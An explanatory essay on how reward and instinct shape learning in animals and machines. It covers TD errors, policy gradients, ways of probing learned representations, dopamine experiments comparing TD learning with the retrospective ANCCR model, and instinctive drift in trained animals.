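# How reward and instinct drive learning in animals and machines, and what reward makes a learner represent

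## What reward, instinct and representation mean

Reinforcement learning is the process by which an animal or a machine changes its behaviour in response to outcomes that are good or bad for it. When the learner tries something, the outcome makes it more or less likely to do the same thing again. Every learner starts with something built in. A newborn animal inherits reflexes, appetites and the wiring of its nervous system, and a designer gives an artificial agent its network, starting weights and scoring rule.

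The effect of all this on the inside of the learner is less obvious. Two learners that meet the same world but are rewarded for different things might come to represent it differently, so that one distinguishes situations that the other represents as the same. Suppose two neural networks are given the same pictures of fruit. One is rewarded for picking ripe fruit, the other for picking fruit small enough to fit in a box. Both might end up representing ripeness and size, since both properties are present in the pictures. Or each might represent only the property its reward depends on. The claim that a learner's training goal determines what it comes to represent needs some definitions before anyone can test it.

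### Reward, return, value and policy

Reward can mean either a number that scores how good a moment is for the learner or, with animals, the outcome itself, such as a drop of juice. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) use the word only for the number. They doubt that any animal brain holds a single master signal like this, and treat the number as representing the combined effect of many neural systems that assess sensations and states.

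Time runs in steps. At each step the learner is in a state s, meaning whatever information it has about its surroundings. It takes an action a, receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′. Its policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The return is all the reward from now on, with later reward usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return, while at γ = 1 delay does not reduce a reward's contribution. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the learner would get by starting in that state and following its policy.

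A state can give almost no reward and still have a high value, because states that give a lot of reward usually follow it. Good decisions depend on value, which is harder to determine than reward because the learner receives reward immediately but has to estimate value from experience.

### The prediction error

One way to estimate value is to wait for each attempt to end and then average the returns. Sutton and Barto use a commuter to show why waiting is wasteful. She expects a 30-minute drive home, but after 25 minutes she is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. She already knows that 30 was too low, so she can move her first estimate towards 50 before she gets home.

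Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this at every step. It compares the old estimate, V(s), with a slightly better-informed one, which consists of the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted value of the new state. The difference is the TD error, δ, and the learner moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) := V(s) + αδ

In a simple example, a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a reward of 1 always follows it. α is 0.1, γ is 1, and all values start at zero. Each trial ends with the reward, so nothing of value comes after it. On the first trial the reward is a complete surprise, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises to 0.1. On the second trial δ is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the light's value and the reward, so after n trials the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. After ten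 trials it is about 0.65, and the surprise at the reward has shrunk to about 0.35.

The rest of the prediction error now occurs when the light comes on. At that moment the learner moves from a state with value zero to one with value V(light) and has not yet received a reward, so δ equals V(light).

| Trial | Surprise when the light comes on | Surprise when the reward arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
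| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 21 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 51 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two errors always add up to the reward. If the experimenter withholds the reward on trial 11, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.65 = −0.65, which is as large as the expected reward but negative. The error moves no further back than the light because moments like those before it usually lead to neither the light nor a reward, so their value stays close to zero.

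When the gap between light and reward is longer, the surprise moves back toward the light in stages. With one extra moment between them, that middle moment has a value of 0.65 after ten trials, while the light has a value of only 0.26, because the light's value can grow only from the value the middle moment has already gained. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, describe the errors as moving backward across the interval in this way, and review the evidence that dopamine neurons signal these errors.

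### Learning values and learning actions

Value-based methods and policy-gradient methods put reward to different uses. A value-based learner treats reward as something to predict. It estimates how much return each state or action leads to, and then it mostly picks whatever has the highest estimate. A policy-gradient learner adjusts the policy directly. In the simplest version, an algorithm by the name of REINFORCE, the learner acts, waits for the return G, and changes the policy's weights θ by

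θ := θ + αG ∇ln π(a|s, θ).

The gradient term is the direction of weight change that makes the same action more likely in the same state, and the return G sets how far the weights move. Designers often subtract an estimate of the state's value from G, which can make the updates much less noisy without changing their average. Actor–critic methods combine the two approaches. A "critic" learns values from the TD error, and an "actor" uses the same error to change the policy.

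The learning method affects what a network must represent, even when the reward is the same. A network that estimates value must represent two states differently if they promise very different amounts of reward, even when both call for the same action. A network that only chooses actions can treat those states as one, but it must distinguish two states of equal value that call for opposite actions, which a network that estimates only state values need not do.

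### Four things that pass for reward

Much confusion comes from using "reward" for the reward itself, the reinforcement signal, the training objective and the learned goal.

The reinforcement signal is the quantity that changes the learner's connections. Sutton and Barto define it as the number that multiplies a vector to produce the weight update. In a few algorithms that number is the reward. In TD learning it is the error δ, which can differ greatly from the reward, as the example with the light shows. By trial 51 the learner receives a reward of 1 and learns almost nothing from it, while the light, which comes with no reward, produces an error of 0.99.

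The training objective is the quantity that the learning procedure improves, such as the accuracy of value estimates, the amount of reward that actions bring in, or the accuracy of predictions about the next input. A learner can have a lot of information about reward without trying to get any. In Sutton and Barto's commuter example, the "rewards" are minutes on the road, which commuters don't want more of, and the procedure only improves the forecasts of travel time.

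The learned goal is what a trained agent pursues in new situations, which may differ from what earned it reward in training. Sutton and Barto's textbook statement that the agent's sole objective is to maximise total reward can mislead readers, because it defines a problem rather than describing what a trained agent pursues. Whether a particular trained agent has that objective has to be tested by experiment.

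### Instinct

Instinct is behaviour, preference or readiness to learn that an animal inherits and does not have to acquire through its own experience. Each of these three has its own place in the equations above.

Ready-made behaviour is a policy that works before any learning has happened. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* tends to keep swimming while the concentration of helpful molecules rises, and it tumbles into a random new direction more often when the concentration falls. Sutton and Barto think learning is unlikely to play any part in this. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, give the example of a newborn gazelle that may have to run from a lion. An animal that had to learn to escape lions by trial and error would probably not survive its first attempt.

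Built-in rewards determine what counts as r. Sutton and Barto call this primary reward, and it comes from mechanisms that evolved in the nervous system. The taste of nourishing food, sexual contact and a successful escape all produce it. These events predicted reproductive success over the animal's ancestral history, but they may no longer do so. In an artificial agent, the designer usually determines what counts as r by writing the reward function.

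Readiness to learn makes some lessons easier to learn than others. The equations can represent it as a difference in step size, α. If an animal's α is 0.1 for one kind of cue and 0.01 for another, ten identical pairings with food give the first cue a value of 0.65 and the second about 0.10. Readiness can also depend on the senses, because if they never register a cue, no amount of reward will attach a value to it.

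Real animals combine the three. A gazelle calf struggles to its feet minutes after birth and runs at 20 miles per hour half an hour later. Sutton and Barto still count it as a learner because practice makes its running more efficient. This combination makes comparisons between species hard to interpret. If two species represent the same scene differently, the cause may be either different rewards or wiring that existed before any reward.

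### How to measure a representation

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a learner distinguishes some situations and treats others as alike. Treating different situations as alike can make a learner perform worse even when the reward stays the same, as a small example in Sutton and Barto's book shows. A corridor has three squares and an exit at the right-hand end, and the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step. In the middle square the controls are reversed, so "left" moves the agent right. An agent that could tell the squares apart would get out in three steps. Sutton and Barto give their agent features that are identical in all three squares. Its best policy is to choose "right" with a probability of about 0.59, which takes 11.6 steps on average. A value-based agent that picks one favourite action 95 per cent of the time takes more than 44.

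One way to find out what a learner distinguishes is to train a probe, a small and often linear model that predicts a chosen property from the learner's internal activity. In the fruit example, the researcher would record a network's activity for a few thousand pictures, fit the probe to predict size from that activity, and test it on new pictures. If the predictions are good, the activity contains information about size in a form that a simple model can extract.

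Representational similarity analysis compares two learners' representations without requiring anyone to choose a property beforehand. The researcher shows both learners the same n situations and measures, within each learner, how far apart the activity patterns are for every pair. Each learner then has a list of n(n − 1)/2 distances, and the correlation between the two lists measures how alike the representations are. Because the method compares distances rather than single neurons, it works between networks of different sizes, or between a network and a mouse. For example, four pictures of fruit (small ripe, large ripe, small unripe, large unripe) give six distances. If reward has shaped the representations, the network that earns points for ripeness should place the two ripe fruits close together, and the network that earns points for size should place the two small ones close together.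 The difference between these networks has to exceed the difference between two copies of one network trained with the same reward but different random starting weights.

The remaining method is to intervene. The researcher erases the part of the network's activity that carries information about ripeness, or shifts it from the "unripe" pattern to the "ripe" one, and checks whether the network's choices change. In animals, researchers can excite or silence chosen neurons with light.

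Intervention matters because a successful probe does not show that the learner uses the information. A network might have one internal unit that tracks ripeness and another that tracks size, but make its choices using the ripeness unit alone. A probe could then read size perfectly, yet changing the size unit would not change which fruit the network picks. A probe may also succeed on a network that has learned nothing, because even random, untrained weights pass on much of the input, so it is sensible to run the same probe on an untrained copy for comparison. A powerful probe can compute a property that the network never computed, and if ripe fruit tends to be large, a probe for size may really be reading ripeness. Interventions have a weakness too, since an artificial change can produce activity that no real picture would cause, and a change in behaviour may then only mean that the intervention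 disrupted the network.

### Does reward suffice, or does the input do most of the work?

Silver and colleagues hold the most ambitious view of reward. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They argue that in a rich environment, even a simple reward can require perception, memory, planning and some social skill. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, handle them in wind and snow, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels. They also cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program. In Go, its reward is zero until the last move, then plus 1 for a win or minus 1 for a loss, yet it learned openings, tactics and a sense of the whole board.

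They apply this to perception. Machine vision usually learns from labelled examples, where all mistakes of the same kind count equally. Reward, unlike a label, reflects an animal's situation, since mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous when the animal is swimming.

Silver and colleagues claim that in a complex world, almost any of many simple rewards would be enough to produce these abilities. This is stronger than the trivial claim that one can invent a special reward for each ability. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They also allow that an agent may maximise reward indirectly, with representation learning as a subgoal.

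The opposite view is that most knowledge comes from the structure of the input and reward adds little. Objects persist when something hides them, and words follow one another in patterns. A learner that predicts what it will see or hear next must pick up these regularities, and it can do so without ever receiving a reward. The input also supplies far more data than reward does. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades takes 80,000 bits to store, while recording whether a reward followed takes at most one. A learner that uses only that one bit has very little from which to build a visual system. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that predicting text in large collections has brought significant success on many separate language problems, but they doubt that it is sufficient, because people use language to get things done.

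I think it is fair to object that the count of bits overstates the case, since most of those 80,000 bits record details like the exact grain of the bark, which no squirrel needs. A learner with limited capacity has to choose what to keep, and reward gives it a standard for choosing. But prediction also gives it one, which is to keep whatever helps to forecast the next input. So the disagreement is about whether the predictable features of the world are mostly the same as those worth having.

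Published criticism of the hypothesis extends beyond the learner's input. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation cannot explain knowledge, learning or perception. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to reducing reward to a single number. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, argue that agents which maximise an external reward become specialists. An agent trained on the reward for a single task often struggles with new tasks that its training never rewarded, and it does not build the general internal representations that would help it adapt. If Zhou and colleagues are right, reward fits an agent's representations too closely to the task it was trained on. Silver and colleagues, by contrast, expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, which would make the particular goal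 matter less.

If the two fruit networks form similar representations, the result fits both the view that the input determines what a network represents and the view that a rich world produces similar abilities under almost any reward. It helps to add a third network that sees the same pictures and learns only to predict them, with no reward. If its representations match those of the other two, reward added little. If the two rewarded networks differ from it, and also differ from each other in line with what each earned points for, then reward shaped what they represent.

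## Dopamine neurons in conditioned animals

A small group of neurons in the midbrain releases the chemical dopamine across large parts of the brain. Much of it reaches the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps animals learn and choose actions. Several older findings connect dopamine with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effect on the cells that receive it. Rats press bars to excite dopamine pathways through an electrode, and often prefer this to food or sex. Animals are slower to learn to press a bar for food when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors.

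These findings would fit a signal for reward, value or prediction error. To tell these three possibilities apart, researchers had to record the neurons while an animal learned.

### How the response moves from the juice to the light

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory made such recordings in alert monkeys, and *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared them with TD learning. In one task a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have come.

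Each of these observations matches a case of the TD error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). In the table, the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1.

| Moment | Firing | r | γV(s′) | V(s) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before training | Burst | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light comes on after training | Burst | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected juice arrives | No change | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | Dip | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

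The dopamine neurons stopped responding to the juice after training, so they were not signaling reward alone. Their activity also did not stay high between the light and the juice, as it would have if they were signaling value alone.

The neurons responded in much the same way to a piece of apple as to a drop of juice. A signal this uniform cannot identify the reward or the earlier event that should get credit for it. In the model of Schultz and colleagues, the learner's representation determines which events get credit. The change in a connection's weight is the learning rate times the error times the activity of that connection's input, so the same burst of dopamine changes only the connections whose inputs were active.

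The dip is harder to explain. It came more than a second after the light, with no event in between to mark the time, so the monkey's brain must have tracked the time since the light came on. Schultz and colleagues built this into their model by representing the light with many internal signals, each with its own weight. The first is active one time step after the light comes on, the second two steps after, and so on. They trained the model with a reward 20 steps after the cue, and its error changed over training much as the monkeys' dopamine firing had. But they admitted that neuroscientists knew virtually nothing about how a brain represents a stimulus over such periods, and they called all schemes of this kind "underconstrained".

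### Looking back from a reward

A TD learner predicts future reward. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals instead learn by looking back from a reward to find its cause. They called their model "adjusted net contingency for causal relations" (ANCCR).

It works as follows. The animal keeps a fading memory of recent events. When something meaningful happens, such as a reward, it checks which events are still in memory and updates its estimate of how often each cue comes before that reward, p(cue | reward). Meanwhile it keeps a running estimate of how often cues and rewards occur overall. To decide what to do when it hears a tone, it needs the forward probability, which is how likely a reward is now that the tone has sounded. Bayes' rule supplies this:

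p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, sugar water follows it ten times, and sugar water never comes without the tone. The tone came before every reward, so the retrospective probability, p(cue | reward), is 1. Rewards are a tenth as common as tones, so the forward probability, p(reward | cue), is 0.1.

The model's main quantity is the contingency between cue and reward, which is how much more often they occur together than expected from their overall rates. The model adjusts this contingency for other cues that already explain the reward. In the model, dopamine signals the adjusted contingency and controls how much the animal learns at that moment. Dopamine would still be a reinforcement signal, but not an error in predicting value.

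ANCCR also predicts a dopamine response to a cue once the animal has learned that the cue comes before reward, so the monkey recordings alone do not show which of the two theories is right. The theories' predictions differ more sharply on how fast an animal should learn when rewards are rare.

### A tenth of the rewards in the same training time

The terms in Bayes' rule have to cover the same stretch of the past. If an animal combined p(cue | reward) from the last hour with event rates from the last minute, it would go wrong whenever the world had changed during the hour. But it updates the event rates all the time, and p(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives. If rewards come ten times less often, each one has to count about ten times as much, or the backward estimate would cover ten times as much of the past as the rates do. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards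 controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, derive the learning rate that keeps the two in step:

α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(T/dt)

Here T is the time between rewards, dt is the model's time step and α₀ is a small basic learning rate. When α is small, it is approximately α₀T/dt, so doubling the time between rewards roughly doubles how much the animal learns from each one.

The test used thirsty mice. A head ring held each mouse in front of a spout, a tone sounded for a quarter of a second, and a drop of sugar water followed one second later. Trials were 60 seconds apart on average for 19 mice and 600 seconds apart for another 19. Sessions lasted about an hour a day, so the first group got 50 rewards a day and the second got six. A mouse counted as having learned once it began to lick at the tone, before the sugar water came.

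Mice in the 60-second group needed 94 trials on average and mice in the 600-second group needed 8.8, which is roughly an hour and a half of training for both. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, began responding to the tone after 36 trials in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group. Groups with waits of 30 and 300 seconds needed 176 and 16.7 trials. Across waits of 30 to 600 seconds, the number of rewards per hour varied about twentyfold, but the training time needed hardly changed.

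An idealised example shows how this differs from learning at a fixed rate. One mouse gets a reward every 60 seconds for an hour and another gets one every 600 seconds. The association between tone and reward starts at zero, and each reward closes a fraction α of the remaining gap to 1.

| Rule | Time between rewards | Rewards in one hour | α | Association after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α | 60 s | 60 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
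| Fixed α | 600 s | 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| α grows with the interval | 60 s | 60 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| α grows with the interval | 600 s | 6 | 0.096 | 0.45 |

Under the second rule, the two mice end up having learned the same amount. After n rewards, the remaining gap is (1 − α)ⁿ, which equals (1 − α₀)^(nT/dt) by the formula above. Since nT is the total training time, the gap doesn't depend separately on the number of rewards.

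Standard TD learning does not predict this, because its α is a free parameter that the theory does not tie to the time between rewards. A TD learner can still benefit from long waits if it attaches a value to the surroundings in which it waits, because a long wait without reward lowers that value and makes the tone a larger positive surprise. Burke and colleagues simulated such a model with many combinations of settings, and even the best one needed more total training time as the waits grew. They also tried scaling α by hand in a TD model. On their measure of fit, where lower is better, ANCCR scored 347, the hand-scaled TD model 353 and the ordinary TD model 446. They rightly call the hand-scaling ad hoc. Still, most of ANCCR's advantage on this measure seems to come from its rule for α, which a TD theorist could adopt given an independent reason for it.

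The 600-second mice differed from the others in more than the interval. For example, they got fewer rewards a day, which might have kept each reward novel. But mice that got only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned no faster per trial than the other 60-second mice. Keeping such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their last trial made no significant difference either. Other tones during the long waits did not slow learning. Unannounced chocolate milk did, but the mice still learned in 12 trials, whereas they would have needed about 27 if all rewards counted alike. Learning speed seems to depend mainly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

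When sugar water followed only half the tones, mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as mice needed when every tone was rewarded. The tones were still 60 seconds apart, so the time between rewards doubled.

The rule has limits. With an hour between trials, it predicts learning after 1.3 trials, but the mice took 3.6. The task was also easy, since a mouse can hear a single tone in a quiet box without practice. Burke and colleagues suggest that repetition may matter more when an animal has to learn fine distinctions, such as between tones of 440 and 444 hertz. The animal would then have to improve its representation of the tones before it could attach the right value to each.

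The same experiments raised a second problem for TD learning. As the previous section's example with a middle moment showed, value grows first just before the reward and only later at the cue, so a dip at a missing reward should appear at least as early as a burst at the cue. In the mice rewarded half the time, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip only after about 107. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a TD model could fit this if animals learned when the reward comes only after learning that it comes at all. But that order doesn't fit the gradual backward movement of the error that TD learning usually predicts.

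### What a mouse expects while it waits

TD learning does better when rewards also come without the cue. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice with two odours. Water followed odour A 75 per cent of the time and never followed odour B, and 40 per cent of trials had neither odour nor water. They then added water to 75 per cent of these empty trials. For 11 mice the extra water came without warning, and for another 12 a new odour, C, came before it.

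The mice that got unannounced water licked less at odour A, and their dopamine response to it shrank, even though odour A predicted water just as well as before. In the mice that smelled odour C before the extra water, licking at odour A held steady and the dopamine response fell less. Both groups drank the same amount of extra water, so thirst cannot explain the difference.

A common measure of contingency, the chance of water with odour A minus the chance without it, does not explain the difference between the groups either. In both groups, it fell from 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 after the change. Working backwards from the water does not explain the difference, because odour A came before half of all rewards in both groups.

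In a TD model, the response to odour A is the discounted value of the state the odour brings minus the value of the waiting state before it. If odour A is worth 0.7, waiting is worth nothing, and discounting over such a short time is slight, the response is about 0.7. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.3, the response falls to about 0.4, even though the value of odour A has not changed. Mice that got unannounced water also licked more between trials, which supports this explanation.

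The explanation depends on how the mouse represents the wait. In the simplest TD model, the chain of states that starts with the odour ends when the water arrives. Waiting then has no state and no value, so the model wrongly predicts no change in either group. Qian and colleagues also tried a chain of states that continues through the whole wait, as if the mouse had a perfect clock. This model also makes a wrong prediction, a fall in both groups, because at any moment the next water is equally far off whether or not an odour will announce it. TD learning reproduced the results only with a more suitable representation of the wait.

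A model is not very convincing if its states were chosen by hand until it fit, so Qian and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, to predict value by TD learning. The networks developed internal states similar to those of the best handmade model. This suggests that learning to predict reward can produce the representation that the TD account depends on, at least in a network.

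Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a preprint from the laboratory that developed ANCCR, give a different explanation, in which cues that precede the same reward can come to share a representation. If a mouse treats odours A and C partly as one thing, "an odour", then odour C's rewards still follow an odour and so protect what the mouse has learned about odour A, whereas unannounced water does not. They cite how quickly Qian and colleagues' mice learned about odour C as evidence, but concede that neither ANCCR nor TD models naturally include such sharing.

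Their own experiments test the theories in another way. Mice learned that sugar water followed each of two tones half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without reward, until the mice stopped licking at it. A second group also heard tone A without reward, but mixed with trials in which sugar water still followed tone B half the time. After a period with no reward for either tone, the original rewards returned. The first group started licking at tone A again within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had when it first learned, and 40 per cent of its mice never started again.

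ANCCR explains this because its estimate of p(cue | reward) changes only when a reward arrives. The first group got no rewards, so this estimate stayed the same while the estimated rate of reward fell to zero. In the second group, every reward after tone B was evidence that rewards come without tone A. In the most telling variant, mice had five days of unrewarded tone A, followed by days of tone B, which was sometimes rewarded. Tone A never sounded on those later days, yet the mice were slow to relearn it afterwards. In the version that mixed the two kinds of training, when the researchers used light to silence dopamine neurons during the rewards that followed tone B, the mice kept their memory of tone A.

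Some TD models preserve an old memory by assuming that the animal infers a new hidden context when rewards stop. But these models predict that mice in the separated version would relearn as fast as the first group, because both had the same days of unrewarded tone A. The kind of recurrent network that Qian and colleagues used also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups. These results are stronger evidence against existing TD models than Burke and colleagues' results are, because no value of α explains why a reward that follows tone B should weaken a memory of tone A days after tone A last sounded.

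### A circuit that takes differences

In October 2025, Campbell and colleagues posted a preprint describing a brain circuit that seems to do the subtraction. The circuit has two cell types, dopamine neurons and striatal neurons called D1 neurons after the dopamine receptor they carry. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports the work along with other scientists' views.

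Natural rewards activate many brain areas at once, so instead of giving mice water after an odour, the team used light to excite the dopamine axons in their nucleus accumbens. The mice's D1 neurons responded more and more strongly to the odour, as they do in animals that learn with real rewards. When the team then stimulated the D1 neurons directly, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and were inhibited after a delay.

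The circuit computes a difference because the inhibition is delayed. If D1 activity represents value, the burst represents the current value, and the inhibition subtracts the value from a moment ago. When value rises suddenly, as at a cue, the burst comes before there is much inhibition to cancel it. While value stays level, excitation and inhibition roughly cancel. When the reward arrives and the expectation of it ends, the leftover inhibition offsets the response to the reward. If no reward comes, nothing offsets the inhibition and the neurons go quiet. These are the cases in the table of the monkeys' responses.

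In mice that had never had odour training or stimulation, dopamine neurons responded in the same way to patterned input from D1 neurons. The ability to compute something close to a TD error therefore appears to exist before the animal learns the task. The animal would inherit this ability and learn from experience the values used in the subtraction.

Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that the study strengthens the prediction-error account. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, replied that the study does not rule out his model, since ANCCR also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham pointed out that the mice were awake, so other brain regions may have contributed, and that the team measured facial expressions, not choices. The result makes it likely that dopamine neurons can compute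 a TD error, but it does not show whether that error sets the speed of learning as TD theory assumes. The learning speed of Burke and colleagues' mice did not match that assumption.

The relative strength of excitation and inhibition also affects how much a delayed reward counts, and so corresponds to γ. Recordings in mice published in 2025 suggest that individual dopamine neurons discount delayed reward at different rates, so that together they carry predictions over several time horizons. Other experiments from the same year suggest that dopamine in the rear of the striatum signals an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it usually does in that situation. This signal could strengthen a habit through repetition alone, regardless of the action's value.

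### Why a steady ramp is a problem

Dopamine sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. Simple TD learning predicts no such ramp once the animal has learned the task, because learning should remove any prediction error that the animal could predict. Suppose a mouse runs through four positions to a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. Once it has learned the route, the positions have values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The error on moving from the first to the second is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729, which is zero, and the error at every later step is also zero.

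Because the values rise, some researchers concluded that dopamine ramps represent value and motivate the animal. Others still explained the ramps as prediction errors, and proposed that the errors persist because of factors such as uncertainty about position or lapses of memory.

Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, looked for the conditions that produce dopamine ramps. Mice heard an eight-second tone and got sugar water one second after it ended. The tone either kept one pitch or changed steadily, so that its pitch indicated how close the reward was. The wait between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramped only when the pitch changed and the average wait was short. In a virtual corridor, where mice ran towards a reward, ramps again appeared only when waits were short on average. In the tone experiment, when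 the pitch changed and the average wait was short, ramps also tended to be weaker on trials that followed a longer wait.

They had predicted this from ANCCR. If events happen often, the animal should keep each one in memory for less time, so that it doesn't link rewards to things that happened long before. With a short memory, only the latest part of the changing tone still counts as a likely cause when the reward comes, and dopamine rises as the tone approaches that part. With a long memory, the start of the tone also counts as a likely cause, and the dopamine response occurs mostly at the start. The mice did respond more strongly to the start of the tone when the waits were long.

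A dual-process theory from 2026 keeps the TD error and assumes that the brain estimates value in two ways. One system slowly stores values in the striatum by TD learning. The other infers them quickly from a mental map, for instance from the distance to a known reward. The inferred values enter only one side of the comparison:

δ = r + γ[kV_inferred(s′) + (1 − k)V_stored(s′)] − V_stored(s)

The number k sets the weight given to the inferred values. The subtraction uses only the stored values because the error has to correct them.

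If k is 0.5 and the mouse in the four-position example knows where the reward is before it has stored any values, the errors on its three moves form a rising ramp of 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45. As the stored values approach the inferred ones, all three errors shrink to zero. The theory therefore predicts that ramps appear early in a familiar kind of task and fade with long practice. Mice that ran back and forth on a track between a large and a small reward showed this pattern, and their ramps returned when the rewards changed places.

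Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that this fading does not fit a simple rule based on the wait between trials. In their own experiment with tones, ramps stayed stable over eight days. But the dual-process equation does not include the wait between trials, so it does not directly explain why a ramp appears on the first day of short waits and vanishes on the first day of long ones. An added assumption could let either theory explain the other's best result, but so far neither explains both.

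### Can any result count against TD learning?

Critics of TD learning often complain that it cannot be proven wrong, because when a prediction fails, its defenders can usually find a different list of states that fits the data. Floeder and colleagues recall a similar argument that their group made earlier. TD models of conditioning often start with a chain of states between cue and reward, but an animal could know that such a chain is useful only after it had learned about the reward.

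The complaint is fair when theorists choose the states after seeing the data. Once they fix the states, TD models fail quite easily. Qian and colleagues' results ruled out a model with no states during the wait and a model with a perfect clock. Training a network to find its own states is stricter still, since the modeller no longer picks them. This kind of network failed on the relearning experiments. Burke and colleagues' simulations varied the number of internal signals each event sets off, along with other settings, and no combination they tried gave a constant training time. That rules out one large family of TD models, though not all of them.

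ANCCR has the same freedom. To explain odour C, its supporters assume that the mouse treats two odours as partly the same event. Ramps also occur when an animal times its own action without an outside cue, and Floeder and colleagues suggest that learned internal states can take the place of cues. They stress that these states would not exist before learning, which answers their group's own earlier objection. But ANCCR's predictions still depend on what the animal counts as an event, just as TD learning's depend on what it counts as a state.

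Neither theory of the dopamine signal is complete, then, without a theory of the animal's representation. A fairer test of the two theories would measure that representation first. Researchers could record from areas that send input to the striatum while mice smell odours A and C and while they wait between trials. They could then work out which moments the mice treat as alike before fitting any model of dopamine. If odours A and C produce similar activity, ANCCR's explanation of the odour experiment becomes more plausible. If they produce quite different activity, and the activity during the wait has the form that Qian and colleagues' networks developed, the TD explanation becomes more plausible.

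## Animals whose instincts limit what reward can teach

The dopamine experiments rewarded mice and monkeys for behaviour close to what they would have done anyway. A thirsty mouse licks at a spout and a monkey reaches for juice with little training. When the rewarded behaviour differs from the inherited behaviour, reward often fails to teach what it should under a simple theory of reinforcement.

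### Raccoons and pigs that stopped earning their food

Keller and Marian Breland studied under B. F. Skinner, the psychologist best known for training animals with reward, and started a business using the same approach. They trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, fairs and television commercials. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes the problems that kept recurring in this training.

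One raccoon had to put coins in a metal box to get food. It soon learned to pick up a coin but was slow to let go. When the task required two coins, it rubbed them together for seconds or even minutes and dipped them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse with time, although it earned no food, and the Brelands had to give up the exhibit.

Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They did this quickly at first, but over weeks or months, pig after pig began dropping the coins on the way, rooting at them with its snout and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. Extra hunger only strengthened the habit, even when a pig was too slow to earn enough to eat.

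Reward should have discouraged these habits, because they delayed the food. Suppose a pig discounts food by 1 per cent for every second of delay. The food keeps 90 per cent of its value after ten seconds, but only 0.2 per cent after ten minutes. The pigs had already learned the fast way, so a lack of knowledge or practice doesn't explain why they slowed down.

Breland and Breland noticed that the intruding behaviour was always part of how the species gets food in nature. Pigs root, and a raccoon's rubbing may strip the shell from a crayfish. They called this shift of learned behaviour towards instinctive behaviour, when the two are close, "instinctive drift". They concluded that psychologists had been wrong to treat an animal as a blank slate, ignore differences between species, and assume that any response can be attached about equally well to any stimulus. Some of Skinner's followers thought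 the couple had abandoned the field, and Marian Breland Bailey recalled in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms* that Skinner at first thought so too.

The Brelands reported what they had observed as trainers. They had no comparison groups, gave few counts, and chose their examples "more or less at random" from a large number of failures. They could not tell an inherited response to anything connected with food from a habit that reward had strengthened by accident. Skinner had called such accidental habits "superstition", and the Brelands conceded that this might explain one of their cases. In that case, chickens that only had to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds to get food often began to scratch at it. The food came whether or not they scratched, so for these chickens each meal followed a bout of scratching.

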